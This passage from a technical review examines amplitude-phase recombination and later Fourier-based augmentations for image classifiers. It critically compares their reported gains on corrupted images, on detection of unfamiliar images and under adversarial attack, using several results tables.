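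The templates show what a Fourier coefficient measures, but they are no reason to prefer phase to amplitude, because both come from the same comparisons. For the slow wave of the four-pixel row x = (3, 1, 0, 0), the cosine pattern compares the first pixel with the third and gives 3 − 0 = 3. The sine pattern compares the fourth with the second and gives 0 − 1 = −1. Together these results form the coefficient 3 − i, which can be drawn as an arrow. The arrow's angle, −18°, is the phase, and its length, 3.16, is the amplitude.

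Later researchers have nonetheless often treated the claim as a finding. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues for the finding that convolutional networks over-rely on amplitude compared with humans. It adds that such work only alters the input images, and so doesn't locate the information a trained network uses to make its decision.

### How APR trains a network

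The remedy uses the swap itself. In APR-P, where P stands for pair, Chen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, and make a second copy of the batch in random order.
2. Match each image xᵢ with the image xⱼ at the same place in the shuffled copy.
3. Transform both, keep the phase of xᵢ and take the amplitude of xⱼ.
4. Transform back to obtain a swapped image, and give it the label yᵢ of the phase donor.
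5. Train the network on the result with the usual loss.

In the notation used earlier, with IDFT for the inverse transform, the new image is

APR-P(xᵢ, xⱼ) = IDFT(A(xⱼ) · e^(iP(xᵢ))), with label yᵢ

The reverse combination gives a second training image, with label yⱼ. According to *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023), APR-P trains on the clean images as well as the swapped ones.

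In the four-pixel example, APR-P adds the two swapped rows to the training set, each labelled by its phase donor. The brightest-pixel rule is right on all four rows, but the slow-wave rule is now right on only two. Training lowers the loss by moving the network away from rules like the slow-wave rule, and it also penalises a network that judges by average colour. It need not teach the network anything about shape beyond what is needed to predict the phase donor's label.

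APR-S (S for "single") uses only one picture. It makes two copies altered by randomly chosen operations, combines the phase of one with the amplitude of the other, and keeps the picture's label. Chen and colleagues list nine operations: two that stretch or even out the range of brightness, one that reduces the number of brightness levels, one that inverts bright pixels, rotation, and shearing or shifting the picture horizontally or vertically. They left out operations that might overlap with the test corruptions, such as changing the contrast or brightness.

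Some of these operations affect one spectrum much more than the other. A shift changes only the phases, apart from border effects, so if both copies are only shifted, the swap produces a shifted picture. Rotating a picture also rotates its amplitude spectrum, so after the swap, the waves that formed an edge in one direction have strengths suited to an edge in another. As a result, APR-S pictures look more like their originals than APR-P pictures do.

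APR-P takes amplitudes from a random picture, so they carry almost no information about the swapped image's label, whereas APR-S takes them from another copy of the same picture, so they remain informative about its category. If APR-S makes a network more robust, it is more likely because the network trains on more varied pictures than because amplitude no longer predicts the label.

APR-SP combines APR-P and APR-S. In the code that Chen and colleagues published, training uses APR-P by default, and users can add APR-S.

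### Labelling by phase or by amplitude

The choice of label is the part of APR-P that comes most directly from the theory, and Chen and colleagues tested it. They gave a ResNet-18 two final layers, one to name the phase donor and one to name the amplitude donor. For a swapped image with phase label yᵢ and amplitude label yⱼ, the training loss was

λ · loss(phase layer, yᵢ) + (1 − λ) · loss(amplitude layer, yⱼ)

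To classify a test image, they added the outputs of the two layers using the same weights, λ and 1 − λ. This makes sense for an ordinary picture, because both spectra belong to the same object and both layers should predict its class.

As λ rose from 0 to 1, the network became more accurate on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy rose even more on CIFAR-10-C. It also became better at recognising SVHN digits as unfamiliar. The accuracy axis in Chen and colleagues' graph runs only from 75% to 95%, so accuracy apparently stayed above 75% even at λ = 0, when the network was trained only to name the category of the image that supplied the amplitude. If so, amplitude holds a good deal of information about CIFAR-10 categories, part of which may be colour.

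Phase labels are therefore the better choice for training on swapped images. Chen and colleagues see the result as further proof of their corollaries, but they had explicitly trained these networks to follow either the amplitude donor or the phase donor. An ordinary network isn't trained to follow either one, so it could rely on amplitude and phase in any proportion.

### Results on corrupted images

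APR worked very well on small pictures by the standards of 2021. Chen and colleagues trained four designs of convolutional network, and APR-SP reduced their average error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% with standard training to 10.0%, and on CIFAR-100-C from 55.6% to 33.9%. The average error on clean CIFAR-10 images also fell, from 5.4% to 4.7%.

The main competitor was a method introduced in *AugMix* (2019). It applies short random chains of operations to a picture, blends the results with each other and with the original, and adds a loss that penalises the network when its outputs differ between altered versions of the same picture. AugMix had average errors of 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 38.3% on CIFAR-100-C. *AugMix* also tests the method with parts removed one at a time, which helps to judge how much of APR's improvement comes from the swap. The table gives error rates for one of the four designs,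 a Wide ResNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| APR-P | 18.3% | 44.7% |
| Random operations only | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations and blending | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| AugMix, with blending and extra loss | 11.2% | 35.9% |
| APR-S | 10.6% | 35.5% |
| APR-SP | 9.1% | 32.9% |

Random operations alone did slightly better than APR-P, and they account for 9.9 of the 16.3 points by which APR-S improved on standard training for CIFAR-10-C. The swap in APR-S seems to contribute the rest, without AugMix's extra loss. Chen and colleagues used the same operations as AugMix, but the comparison isn't exact because they trained for 200 passes through the data, while *AugMix* reports 100 for this design. On the ResNeXt, which both groups trained for 200 passes, APR-S and AugMix were practically equal on CIFAR-10-C (11.0% and 10.9%), while APR-SP still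 did better at 9.1%.

The gains were smaller on ImageNet-C. All the networks in the next table are ResNet-50s. Stylised training adds pictures repainted in other styles, as in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments. DeepAugment passes pictures through image-processing networks with distorted weights and internal signals.

| Training | Error on clean ImageNet | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6 |
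| APR-S | 24.5% | 70.5 |
| APR-P | 24.4% | 69.3 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 |
| APR-SP | 24.4% | 65.0 |
| AugMix and stylised training | 25.2% | 64.9 |
| DeepAugment | 26.3% | 63.1 |
| DeepAugment and APR-SP | 26.4% | 57.5 |

APR-SP did better than AugMix on corrupted pictures but worse on clean ones, where it was also half a point worse than standard training. Chen and colleagues do not list AugMix combined with stylised training, which had matched APR-SP in results already reported in *AugMix*.

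Their DeepAugment figures come from their own reproduction. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced DeepAugment, reports a mean corruption error of 60.4 for DeepAugment alone and 53.6 for DeepAugment with AugMix. Both are lower than the corresponding results of Chen and colleagues. The drop from 63.1 to 57.5 shows that adding APR-SP to DeepAugment reduces the error under the same training conditions, but 57.5 was not the best result known at the time.

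The swap reduced error much more for some corruptions than for others. With APR-SP, the corruption error fell from 75 to 49 for fog, from 79 to 57 for contrast, and by 19 to 28 points for the three kinds of noise. Glass blur, pixelation and elastic distortion improved by only 6 to 8 points. The error for zoom blur stayed at 80, and adding APR-SP to DeepAugment left it at 79.

Zoom blur, glass blur and elastic distortion all move parts of the picture, which disturbs phase. A method that teaches tolerance of altered amplitudes shouldn't help much with these distortions, so this part of the pattern supports Chen and colleagues' account. The large improvement for noise fits their account less well, because noise disturbs phase as much as amplitude. AugMix lowered the error for zoom blur to 66, perhaps because blending a picture with shifted and stretched copies of itself produces a similar effect.

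Chen and colleagues kept changes of brightness and contrast out of APR-S because ImageNet-C tests for them. But every APR-P image takes its average brightness and contrast from another picture, so APR-P trains the network on both kinds of change anyway, which they don't discuss. The overlap can't explain the gains on noise, and contrast usually varies less between photographs than it does under a severe corruption. Still, the overlap makes the results for brightness and contrast, and perhaps fog, weaker evidence of robustness to unforeseen corruptions.

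Chen and colleagues also tested how each training method affects robustness to different frequencies. They added one wave at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the errors of a Wide ResNet. After standard training, the network tolerated added low-frequency waves, but its error rate exceeded 80% for high-frequency ones. APR-P helped at all frequencies, especially low and middle ones. APR-S helped at high frequencies but left the network sensitive to middle ones, and APR-SP improved robustness to most waves. Adding a wave generally changes both the amplitude and the phase of one Fourier coefficient, so this test can measure sensitivity to frequency but can't separate the effects of amplitude and phase.

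### Detecting unfamiliar images

A network trained on CIFAR-10 assigns every picture to one of ten categories, even a picture of a house number. One can still use its confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any category, to guess whether a picture is of a familiar kind. The usual measure of how well this works is the AUROC, the percentage chance that a random familiar picture gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

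Chen and colleagues tested how well a ResNet-18 could detect unfamiliar pictures, using six collections of them. The mean AUROC was 88.1 with standard training, 93.1 with APR-P, 91.3 with APR-S and 94.7 with APR-SP. The best rival method, CSI, which was designed for this task, averaged 94.0 but did better than APR-SP on the hardest comparison, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (90.5 to 89.5). APR-P helped most with house numbers, raising the score from 88.6 to 98.1.

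Chen and colleagues found that APR-SP raised the AUROC from 40.9 to 62.3 on ImageNet-O, a collection of 2,000 pictures from outside the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The standard network's score was below 50, which means it was usually more confident about the unfamiliar pictures than about the familiar ones. APR-SP corrected that reversal, but 62.3 is still too low to filter out unfamiliar pictures dependably.

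These improvements are consistent with Assumption 2 but do not show that amplitude is the cause. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training picture, raised the mean on the six collections to 91.0, a gain nearly half as large as that from APR-SP. Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, lowered the mean to 77.8. Training can evidently change a network's confidence in either direction for reasons unrelated to the Fourier spectrum.

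### Adversarial attack

To test robustness to deliberate attacks, Chen and colleagues added APR to a fast form of adversarial training that perturbs each training picture with a single gradient step. They then ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training of a ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 83.3% | 43.2% |
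| With Cutout | 81.3% | 41.6% |
| With APR-P | 85.3% | 44.1% |
| With APR-S | 83.5% | 45.0% |
| With APR-SP | 84.3% | 45.7% |

APR-SP improved robust accuracy by 2.5 points and clean accuracy by one point. The 0.9-point gain from APR-P alone is about 90 pictures in a test set of 10,000. Chen and colleagues give a single figure for each method, so chance differences between training runs might explain this gain. APR-S gained more, although it leaves the link between amplitude and category largely intact, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the protection comes from breaking this link.

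The improvement was also small compared with what other methods had achieved. RobustBench lists the same fast adversarial training at 43.21%. Its entries from March 2021 include a network of similar size at 56.66%, trained with a million extra synthetic images, and a much larger one at 66.56%, also trained with extra data. By April 2026 the highest entry was 73.71%.

A standardly trained network has a robust accuracy of 0.0% on the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues applied AutoAttack only to networks that already had adversarial training, so their results don't show whether APR provides any resistance by itself. Other researchers tested this over the next two years.

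## 2022 and 2023: splitting adversarial images into amplitude and phase

In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues include adversarial attack among the things that over-dependence on amplitude explains. If so, an attack should do most of its damage through the amplitude spectrum. Tan, Kawamoto and Kera, of Chiba University in Japan, tested this in *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (2022). They separated the amplitude of adversarial images from their phase and tried each part on networks, both as an attack and as training data. Their 2023 follow-up, *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, also re-tested APR and measured how much a network can learn from the amplitude and the phase of a swapped image.

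### Training on each donor's label

For this last measurement, they trained several ResNet-50 networks on altered CIFAR-10 pictures and then tested them on ordinary ones. Some training pictures were swapped images, and others kept their own phases but had every amplitude set to 1.

| Training images | Label | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | On corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Own | 94.1% | 0.0% | 85.2% |
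| Phase only | Own | 87.2% | 15.2% | 81.5% |
| Swapped | Phase donor | 92.7% | 0.2% | 86.5% |
| Swapped | Amplitude donor | 51.7% | 0.0% | 45.5% |
| Swapped | Both donors | 92.3% | 1.5% | 84.9% |

The network that learned the phase donor's label lost only 1.4 points on clean pictures, although it had never seen one in training. Phase therefore holds nearly all the information a convolutional network needs for CIFAR-10. (Tan and colleagues remark that people find these small swapped pictures hard to recognise, which is a caution for anyone who assumes that people effortlessly see the phase donor at 32 by 32 pixels.)

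The network trained with amplitude labels did better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories, so amplitude is informative here too. Tan and colleagues describe this network as struggling, which is fair in comparison with 92.7%. Its accuracy may understate how much information amplitude carries, because the network trained only on swapped pictures and was tested on clean ones. In Chen and colleagues' similar experiment, accuracy apparently stayed above 75% with amplitude labels alone. If their batches also contained clean pictures, as they normally do in APR-P, that could explain the difference.

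The last row bears on Chen and colleagues' first assumption, that a network prefers amplitude by default. The training here rewarded both answers, so a network that strongly preferred amplitude should have scored closer to 51.7% than 92.7%. It scored 92.3%, so it must have learned a lot from phase. The test doesn't show how the network would divide its answers on swapped pictures, because both spectra of a clean picture point to the same category. Tan and colleagues also didn't count an ordinary network's answers on swapped images. They print a few examples, including a picture with a bird's phases and a frog's amplitudes that a ResNet-18 classified as a frog.

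The phase-only network's 15.2% accuracy under PGD may be an artefact rather than real robustness. When all 1,024 amplitudes equal 1, the squared pixel values in each colour channel add up to 1 by Parseval's theorem. A typical pixel is then only 1/32 from zero, which is almost exactly the attack's limit of 8/255. Unless the code rescaled the images, the network was trained on very faint images and then tested on clean ones with pixel values many times larger. Its outputs could have become so extreme that the loss was nearly flat, leaving PGD with almost no gradient to follow.

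### The attack taken apart

To split an attack, Tan and colleagues take a clean image x and its adversarial version x_adv, transform both, and exchange their amplitudes:

x_AA = IDFT(A(x_adv) · e^(iP(x)))

x_AP = IDFT(A(x) · e^(iP(x_adv)))

The first is the adversarial amplitude image, or AA, with the attacked amplitude and the clean phase. The second is the adversarial phase image, or AP, with the attacked phase and the clean amplitude. (In both papers the sentence before the equations lists the two pairs in the wrong order. The equations are right.)

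The four-pixel row x = (3, 1, 0, 0) can serve as an example again. Suppose an attack may change each pixel by up to 0.5 and turns the row into (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0). The slow wave's coefficient moves from 3 − i to 2 − 1.5i, so its amplitude falls from 3.16 to 2.5 and its phase turns from −18° to −37°. The constant and the fast wave change only in amplitude. Recombining gives

- AA ≈ (2.69, 1.15, 0.31, 0.35)
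- AP ≈ (2.76, 1.45, 0.24, −0.45)

The attack changed the pixels by (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The changes in AA and AP add up to about (−0.55, 0.59, 0.55, −0.09), so each image contains roughly one part of the attack. The two parts change the fourth pixel in opposite directions. The changes in either image could exceed the original limit on pixel changes, though here both stay within it.

Tan and colleagues made such images from CIFAR-10 test pictures and gave them to networks with standard training. The table gives error rates.

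| Attack and network | Clean | Full attack | Attacked amplitude only | Attacked phase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ResNet-18 | 5.2% | 34.4% | 22.6% | 27.0% |
| FGSM, Wide ResNet | 6.0% | 33.2% | 21.5% | 26.3% |
| FGSM, DenseNet | 6.6% | 42.7% | 29.6% | 34.8% |
| PGD, ResNet-18 | 5.2% | 99.9% | 37.8% | 76.4% |
| PGD, Wide ResNet | 6.0% | 99.8% | 36.0% | 76.5% |
| PGD, DenseNet | 6.6% | 100.0% | 50.4% | 87.4% |

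With PGD, the altered phases alone still fooled the ResNet-18 on three pictures in four, about twice as often as the altered amplitudes alone. If adversarial weakness came from amplitude, one would expect the opposite. The altered amplitudes still raised the error from 5.2% to 37.8%, however. With the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack, the two parts had nearly equal effects.

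The phase part of an attack could simply be larger than the amplitude part. A weak change in a random direction, such as faint noise, splits evenly between amplitude and phase. But when the change is exactly as strong as the wave it is added to, the squared change in the AP image is on average about 1.6 times that in the AA image. For much stronger changes, the amplitude part is larger. An attack of 8/255 can easily match the strength of a photograph's weak high-frequency waves. Tan and colleagues don't report how far each kind of image lies from the original, so this difference in size may explain some of the gap. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the same reasoning applies to FGSM, where the gap is small.

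Two later papers found the same result. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DAT*, split images from four kinds of attack on a ResNet-18, including FAB and Square Attack from the AutoAttack set, into amplitude and phase. For all four, a network with standard training did worse on the attacked phase than on the attacked amplitude. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*, describe the same experiment in terms of restoring the clean phase or amplitude. Their standard network classified 0% of adversarial images correctly, 47.8% after they restored the clean phase, and 13.4% after they restored the clean amplitude.

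Ordinary training leaves networks more vulnerable to an attack's changes to phase than to its changes to amplitude, but adversarial training nearly removes this imbalance or slightly reverses it. In the same test by Xu, Liu and colleagues, an adversarially trained network scored 46.8% under attack, 69.0% with the clean phase restored and 70.1% with the clean amplitude restored. Li and colleagues found that, after adversarial training, the attacked amplitude did slightly more harm than the attacked phase.

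In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared clean and attacked images across several networks, attacks and perturbation limits. They found that the changes to both amplitude and phase grow with frequency. As with pixel noise, the weak, fine waves are the easiest to disturb. The paper also reports that low-frequency amplitude is almost untouched while phase is damaged at every frequency. But amplitude is measured in brightness units and phase in angles, so this comparison can't settle which is damaged more.

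These results are evidence of how sensitive networks are to tiny changes, but not of which photograph determines a network's answer when one supplies the amplitude and another the phase. Splitting adversarial images into amplitude and phase does rule out the simple explanation that attacks succeed because networks rely on amplitude and would fail if networks relied on phase instead.

### Testing APR again

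If the simple explanation were true, APR should also protect a network with no adversarial training. Chen and colleagues had not tested this, but Tan and colleagues did in 2023. They also trained a network with the random AugMix operations that APR-S uses, without any swap.

| Training | Clean | On corruptions | Under PGD | Under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 66.9% |
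| Random operations only | 94.7% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 66.9% |
| APR-P | 94.0% | 87.4% | 3.6% | 65.1% |
| APR-S | 94.5% | 90.0% | 0.3% | 65.8% |
| APR-SP | 94.3% | 90.1% | 0.9% | 65.5% |

Under PGD, the three versions of APR score between 0.3% and 3.6%, so they give almost no protection. The FGSM scores are weak evidence of robustness, because a standard network with no defence still gets two-thirds of the pictures right under that attack.

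APR did again improve accuracy on corrupted images. The random operations alone account for 2.5 of the 4.0 points that APR-S gained, about the same proportion as in the comparison with AugMix in the previous section, so the swap accounts for some of the gain, but less than half. After standard training, a Wide ResNet of the same size misclassified 26.9% of CIFAR-10-C images in Chen and colleagues' tests, but only about 14.6% in Tan and colleagues' 2022 tests. Neither group explains the gap, so it is best not to compare corruption scores between the two.

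Tan and colleagues then added APR to two forms of adversarial training. The first was plain PGD training, in which the network sees only attacked images. The second was TRADES, which keeps the clean image in the loss and adds a penalty when the attack changes the network's output:

loss(f(x), y) + β · max loss(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean image x, y is the label, x′ is any image within the permitted distance of x, and β sets the weight given to stability relative to accuracy.

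| Training | Clean | Under PGD | On corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, ResNet-50 | 82.8% | 44.4% | 78.9% |
| With APR-P | 65.5% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| With APR-S | 83.7% | 43.6% | 80.7% |
| TRADES (β = 3), ResNet-18 | 82.5% | 43.1% | 79.1% |
| With APR-P | 85.8% | 33.9% | 83.3% |
| With APR-S | 85.2% | 30.8% | 82.1% |

With PGD training, APR left robustness roughly unchanged, and APR-P lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. With TRADES, APR improved clean and corruption accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by 9 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues had found a gain of 2.5 points when they added APR-SP to fast single-step training. In Tan and colleagues' own single-step experiment of 2022, APR raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy under PGD from 19.1% to 36.4%, but the training without APR had largely broken down, for reasons explained below. Whether APR helps against attack therefore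 seems to depend on the training method it is combined with, and it can do real harm.

### Training on part of an attack

Tan and colleagues instead propose Adversarial Amplitude Swap, which can be added to any adversarial training method. At each step, the attack produces x_adv, the swap turns it into an AA or AP image, and the network trains on that image with the original label. Because the attack adapts to the network, the amplitude of an AA image keeps changing during training, while its phase stays that of the clean image. Tan and colleagues argue that this leads the network to rely on phase.

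These are the 2023 results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with PGD training.

| Training images | Clean | On corruptions | Under PGD | Under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 78.9% | 44.4% | 60.0% |
| AA | 89.1% | 85.7% | 50.1% | 74.6% |
| AP | 87.4% | 83.8% | 46.3% | 72.0% |
| Clean and adversarial | 84.7% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 61.4% |
| Clean and AA | 89.3% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 74.3% |
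| Clean and AP | 86.9% | 83.3% | 56.8% | 70.5% |

AA images improved every measure, including clean accuracy. With TRADES on a ResNet-18, they raised accuracy under PGD attack by 1.9 to 8.7 points, depending on β.

The AP results don't fit the proposed explanation well. An AP image has a stable amplitude and a changing phase, so by the same argument it should steer the network towards amplitude. But it also beat ordinary adversarial images on every measure and kept most of the gain in clean accuracy. AA and AP are both weaker attacks. Tan and colleagues point this out and cite earlier work in which milder attacks during training gave better accuracy on clean or corrupted images. That could explain much of the improvement on clean and corrupted images without any special role for phase, although phase may still play some role, since AA did better than AP.

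Tan and colleagues also praise AA training for its similar accuracy on all 15 corruptions. Its accuracy ranges from 81.4% on glass blur to 89.0% on changed brightness, while APR's ranges from 81.5% to 93.5%. The lowest scores are practically the same, so AA training is more even only because it is less accurate on the easier corruptions.

The gain under attack is much less certain. On CIFAR-100, AA training raised clean accuracy from 54.4% to 63.5% but accuracy under PGD only from 20.8% to 21.1%. That difference is 30 images in 10,000, which could easily come from chance variation between two training runs. The 2022 experiments are even less favourable to AA training. The next table gives accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 after training on clean images mixed with either adversarial or AA images.

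| Attack in training | Network | Clean and adversarial | Clean and AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (2022) | ResNet-18 | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| FGSM (2022) | Wide ResNet | 45.7% | 28.7% |
| FGSM (2022) | DenseNet | 31.6% | 22.1% |
| PGD (2022) | ResNet-18 | 53.9% | 47.9% |
| PGD (2022) | Wide ResNet | 46.2% | 42.6% |
| PGD (2022) | DenseNet | 37.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD (2023) | ResNet-50 | 54.3% | 60.4% |

Training on AA images produced less robust networks in five of the six comparisons from 2022, with a gap of 17 points for the Wide ResNet with FGSM training. The same was true for all three networks with PGD training on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was higher with AA images, by 5 to 7 points with PGD training on CIFAR-10. This is the familiar trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and it is what one would predict from training on a weaker attack. The 2023 result for the ResNet-50 reverses this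 pattern, and Tan and colleagues do not discuss why.

One of the 2022 tests used a version of PGD that limits the total squared change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel. In that test, AA images did come out ahead for two of the three networks trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, though by less than 3 points.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The one large success for AA images in the table, the ResNet-18 with FGSM training, is due to catastrophic overfitting. This sometimes happens in single-step adversarial training, when the network becomes excellent at resisting the one-step attack but loses all resistance to other attacks. In 2023, Tan and colleagues reported a ResNet-50 that scored 97.1% under FGSM, 1.5% under PGD and 90.0% on clean pictures. It did better on FGSM pictures than on clean ones, so the perturbation must have contained information about the correct label. FGSM uses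 that label to compute the perturbation, and a network can learn to read the label from it.

Training on AA images prevented the collapse and gave 39.9% under PGD. AP images did about as well, with 40.7%. Since both work, a clean phase can't be the reason. A simpler possibility is that FGSM moves nearly every pixel up or down by the full limit, and any exchange of spectra turns this regular pattern into changes of many sizes, which are harder to recognize.

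The other kind, robust overfitting, develops more slowly and affects PGD training. At some point, often after a cut in the learning rate, accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall as training continues. Tan and colleagues cut the rate at the 100th and 150th passes through the data. In 2022 they found that a Wide ResNet trained on AA images alone still overfitted in this way, and only the mixture of clean and AA images prevented it. In 2023 they reported that, for the same design, both AA images alone and the mixture prevented it, so the evidence is more consistent for the mixture.

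They also trained with a very strong attack that could change each pixel by up to half the full range of brightness. People can barely recognise the resulting pictures, but both the AA and AP versions are easier to make out. A Wide ResNet trained on clean and AA images scored 93.7% on clean images and 86.2% on corrupted ones, compared with 90.0% and 71.0% when trained on clean and adversarial images. But the network trained on AA images scored only 2.1% under ordinary PGD, so it had gained almost no resistance to attack.

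### Results without AutoAttack

Tan and colleagues tested robustness only with FGSM and PGD. These tests are enough to show that APR without adversarial training does not make a network robust, because PGD defeats the network. The gains from Adversarial Amplitude Swap are less certain, because accuracy under PGD can overstate robustness.

Li and colleagues report an advantage under PGD that disappeared under AutoAttack. It came from MART, an established method that gives more weight to training pictures the network misclassifies. Under PGD with 20 steps, a ResNet-18 trained with MART scored 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for plain PGD training. Under AutoAttack, MART scored 47.5% and plain PGD training 47.6%. The gain from AA images in 2023 was larger, at 5.7 points, but not by enough to assume it would hold under AutoAttack.

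There are two further reasons for doubt. First, Tan and colleagues' baseline was probably weak, perhaps because of robust overfitting. It scored 44.4% against PGD, while Li and colleagues' plain PGD training scored 51.3% against PGD with the same limit, step size and number of steps. Both had a clean accuracy of 82.8%. Tan and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and Li and colleagues a ResNet-18, but the larger network would usually do better. Second, AA training raised the ResNet-50's score only to 50.1%, close to what ordinary adversarial training achieved elsewhere.

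The other reason is the gap in accuracy between the two attacks. Li and colleagues' plain PGD network lost less than 6 points when the attack went from one step to twenty, while the network trained on AA images lost 24.5, falling from 74.6% to 50.1%. When extra steps lower accuracy that much, a stronger attack may well lower it further. The network trained on a mixture of clean and AA images scored 60.4% under PGD, which would have beaten every ResNet-18 in Li and colleagues' comparison, where the best score under the same attack was 58.9%. But it also lost 14 points between the two attacks, and without an AutoAttack result we can't tell how much of the 60.4% reflects real robustness.

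## From 2022: later amplitude-mixing augmentations and robustness to corruption and new domains

Most of the training methods that followed APR aim to improve robustness to corrupted pictures and new domains rather than to attacks. Their inventors often credit the gains to phase. But several of the methods disturb phase as well as amplitude, and some don't separate the two at all, so their results can be used to check that explanation.

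### Fine detail from another picture

Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023), in *HybridAugment++*, start from a method that makes no use of the split into amplitude and phase. HybridAugment blurs one training picture, adds the fine detail that the same blur would remove from a second picture, and keeps the first picture's label. If H is the fraction of a wave that survives the blur, each new coefficient is

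F_new = H · F₁ + (1 − H) · F₂

The blur is weak. It spans three pixels with a standard deviation of half a pixel, so H is close to 1 for broad stripes, about 0.57 for the finest horizontal or vertical stripes and 0.33 for the finest diagonal ones. HybridAugment therefore blends two pictures, with the second contributing mainly fine detail, and changes both amplitude and phase at those fine scales.

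HybridAugment++ adds APR. It combines the phases of the blurred first picture with the amplitudes of a third, then adds the fine detail of the second. As printed, the formula makes blurring the first picture pointless. H is positive for every wave, so the blur changes only the amplitudes (apart from border effects), and the swap discards those. The result is an ordinary APR-P picture with the second picture's fine detail added. Both methods also have single-picture versions, which combine altered copies of one picture as APR-S does.

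The table gives average error rates over five designs of convolutional network.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3% | 54.7% |
| APR-P | 19.1% | 47.0% |
| HybridAugment, pairs | 18.3% | 44.0% |
| HybridAugment++, pairs | 14.5% | 40.7% |
| APR-SP | 9.8% | 33.4% |
| HybridAugment, pairs and single | 10.4% | 34.0% |
| HybridAugment++, pairs and single | 8.9% | 31.5% |

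HybridAugment on pairs did slightly better than APR-P without giving phase any special role. Adding detail from other pictures to APR-P pictures lowered the CIFAR-10-C error by another 4.6 points, although this step disturbs the phases that APR is meant to preserve. It also lowered average accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, from 95.0% with APR-P to 92.3% with paired HybridAugment++.

On ImageNet-C the amplitude swap seems to matter more. HybridAugment had a mean corruption error of 71.2, APR-SP 68.9 and HybridAugment++ 67.3. A stronger blur lowered HybridAugment++'s error to 65.8 but raised its error on clean pictures from 23.7% to 25.5%. It also worsened results on ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten different corruptions, so part of the improvement was specific to the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

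### Disturbing the weaker phases

Chen and colleagues had written that common perturbations have little influence on phase. Lee, Lee and Myung (2023), in *Domain Generalization with Vital Phase Augmentation*, counted the changed phases in one ImageNet picture at the middle level of severity, averaged over all the corruption types, and found that most phases had moved. They concluded that a network trained with fixed phases would be vulnerable to such changes. Their method, VIPAug, therefore varies the phases too:

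1. Transform the picture over its rows, columns and three colour channels together.
2. Divide the amplitude spectrum into blocks of two by two neighbouring waves. Call the phase of the strongest wave in each block vital and the other three non-vital.
3. In some training steps, replace the non-vital phases with those of a fractal image, sparing more of them at low frequencies.
4. Add small random angles to all phases, smaller ones to the vital phases.
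5. Combine the result with amplitudes from APR-SP and transform back.

With a ResNet-18, VIPAug lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from APR-SP's 8.7% to 8.4%, and on CIFAR-100-C from 31.5% to 31.2%. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error fell from 67.4 to 65.8. The error dropped by 4 to 6 points for the three kinds of noise but hardly changed for the four kinds of blur. This difference is plausible because noise disturbs the phases of weak waves most.

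Lee and colleagues also tested whether it matters which phases are changed, using a 100-category subset of ImageNet. VIPAug scored 63.2 and APR-SP 65.4, where lower is better. Changing all phases equally gave 64.9 or 66.1, depending on the strength of the change. Changing the phases of the strongest waves most gave 68.2, worse than leaving the phases alone. Lee and colleagues infer that the phases of strong waves hold more of what stays constant between domains. A simpler explanation is that shifting the phase of a strong wave alters the picture more than shifting a weak wave's phase by the same angle, so giving the strongest waves the larger shifts does more damage.

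The random angles seem too small to have much effect. On CIFAR-10, their standard deviations are 0.001 for vital phases and 0.014 for the others. If these are radians, as the formula implies, the larger is 0.8° and would shift a typical pixel by less than one level on the 0–255 scale. Yet this step, without the fractals, reached the full method's 8.4%. The 0.3-point difference from APR-SP could be chance variation between training runs.

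The transform made a larger difference. When Lee and colleagues transformed each colour channel separately, the CIFAR-100-C error rose by 2.3 points, which is more than enough to cancel the advantage over APR-SP. Colour may be part of the reason. A transform that includes the channels gives the picture's average colour a coefficient of its own,

R + G · e^(−2πi/3) + B · e^(−4πi/3)

where R, G and B are the channel averages. The angle of this coefficient is the hue and its length is the strength of the colour. A picture that keeps its phases thus keeps its average hue, whereas a swap done channel by channel takes the whole tint from the amplitude donor.

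### Adding single waves

*Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) introduces Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), which adds one plane wave of random frequency and direction to each colour channel and clips the result, without trying to preserve phase. AFA draws each wave's strength from an exponential distribution, so most waves are weak and a few are strong.

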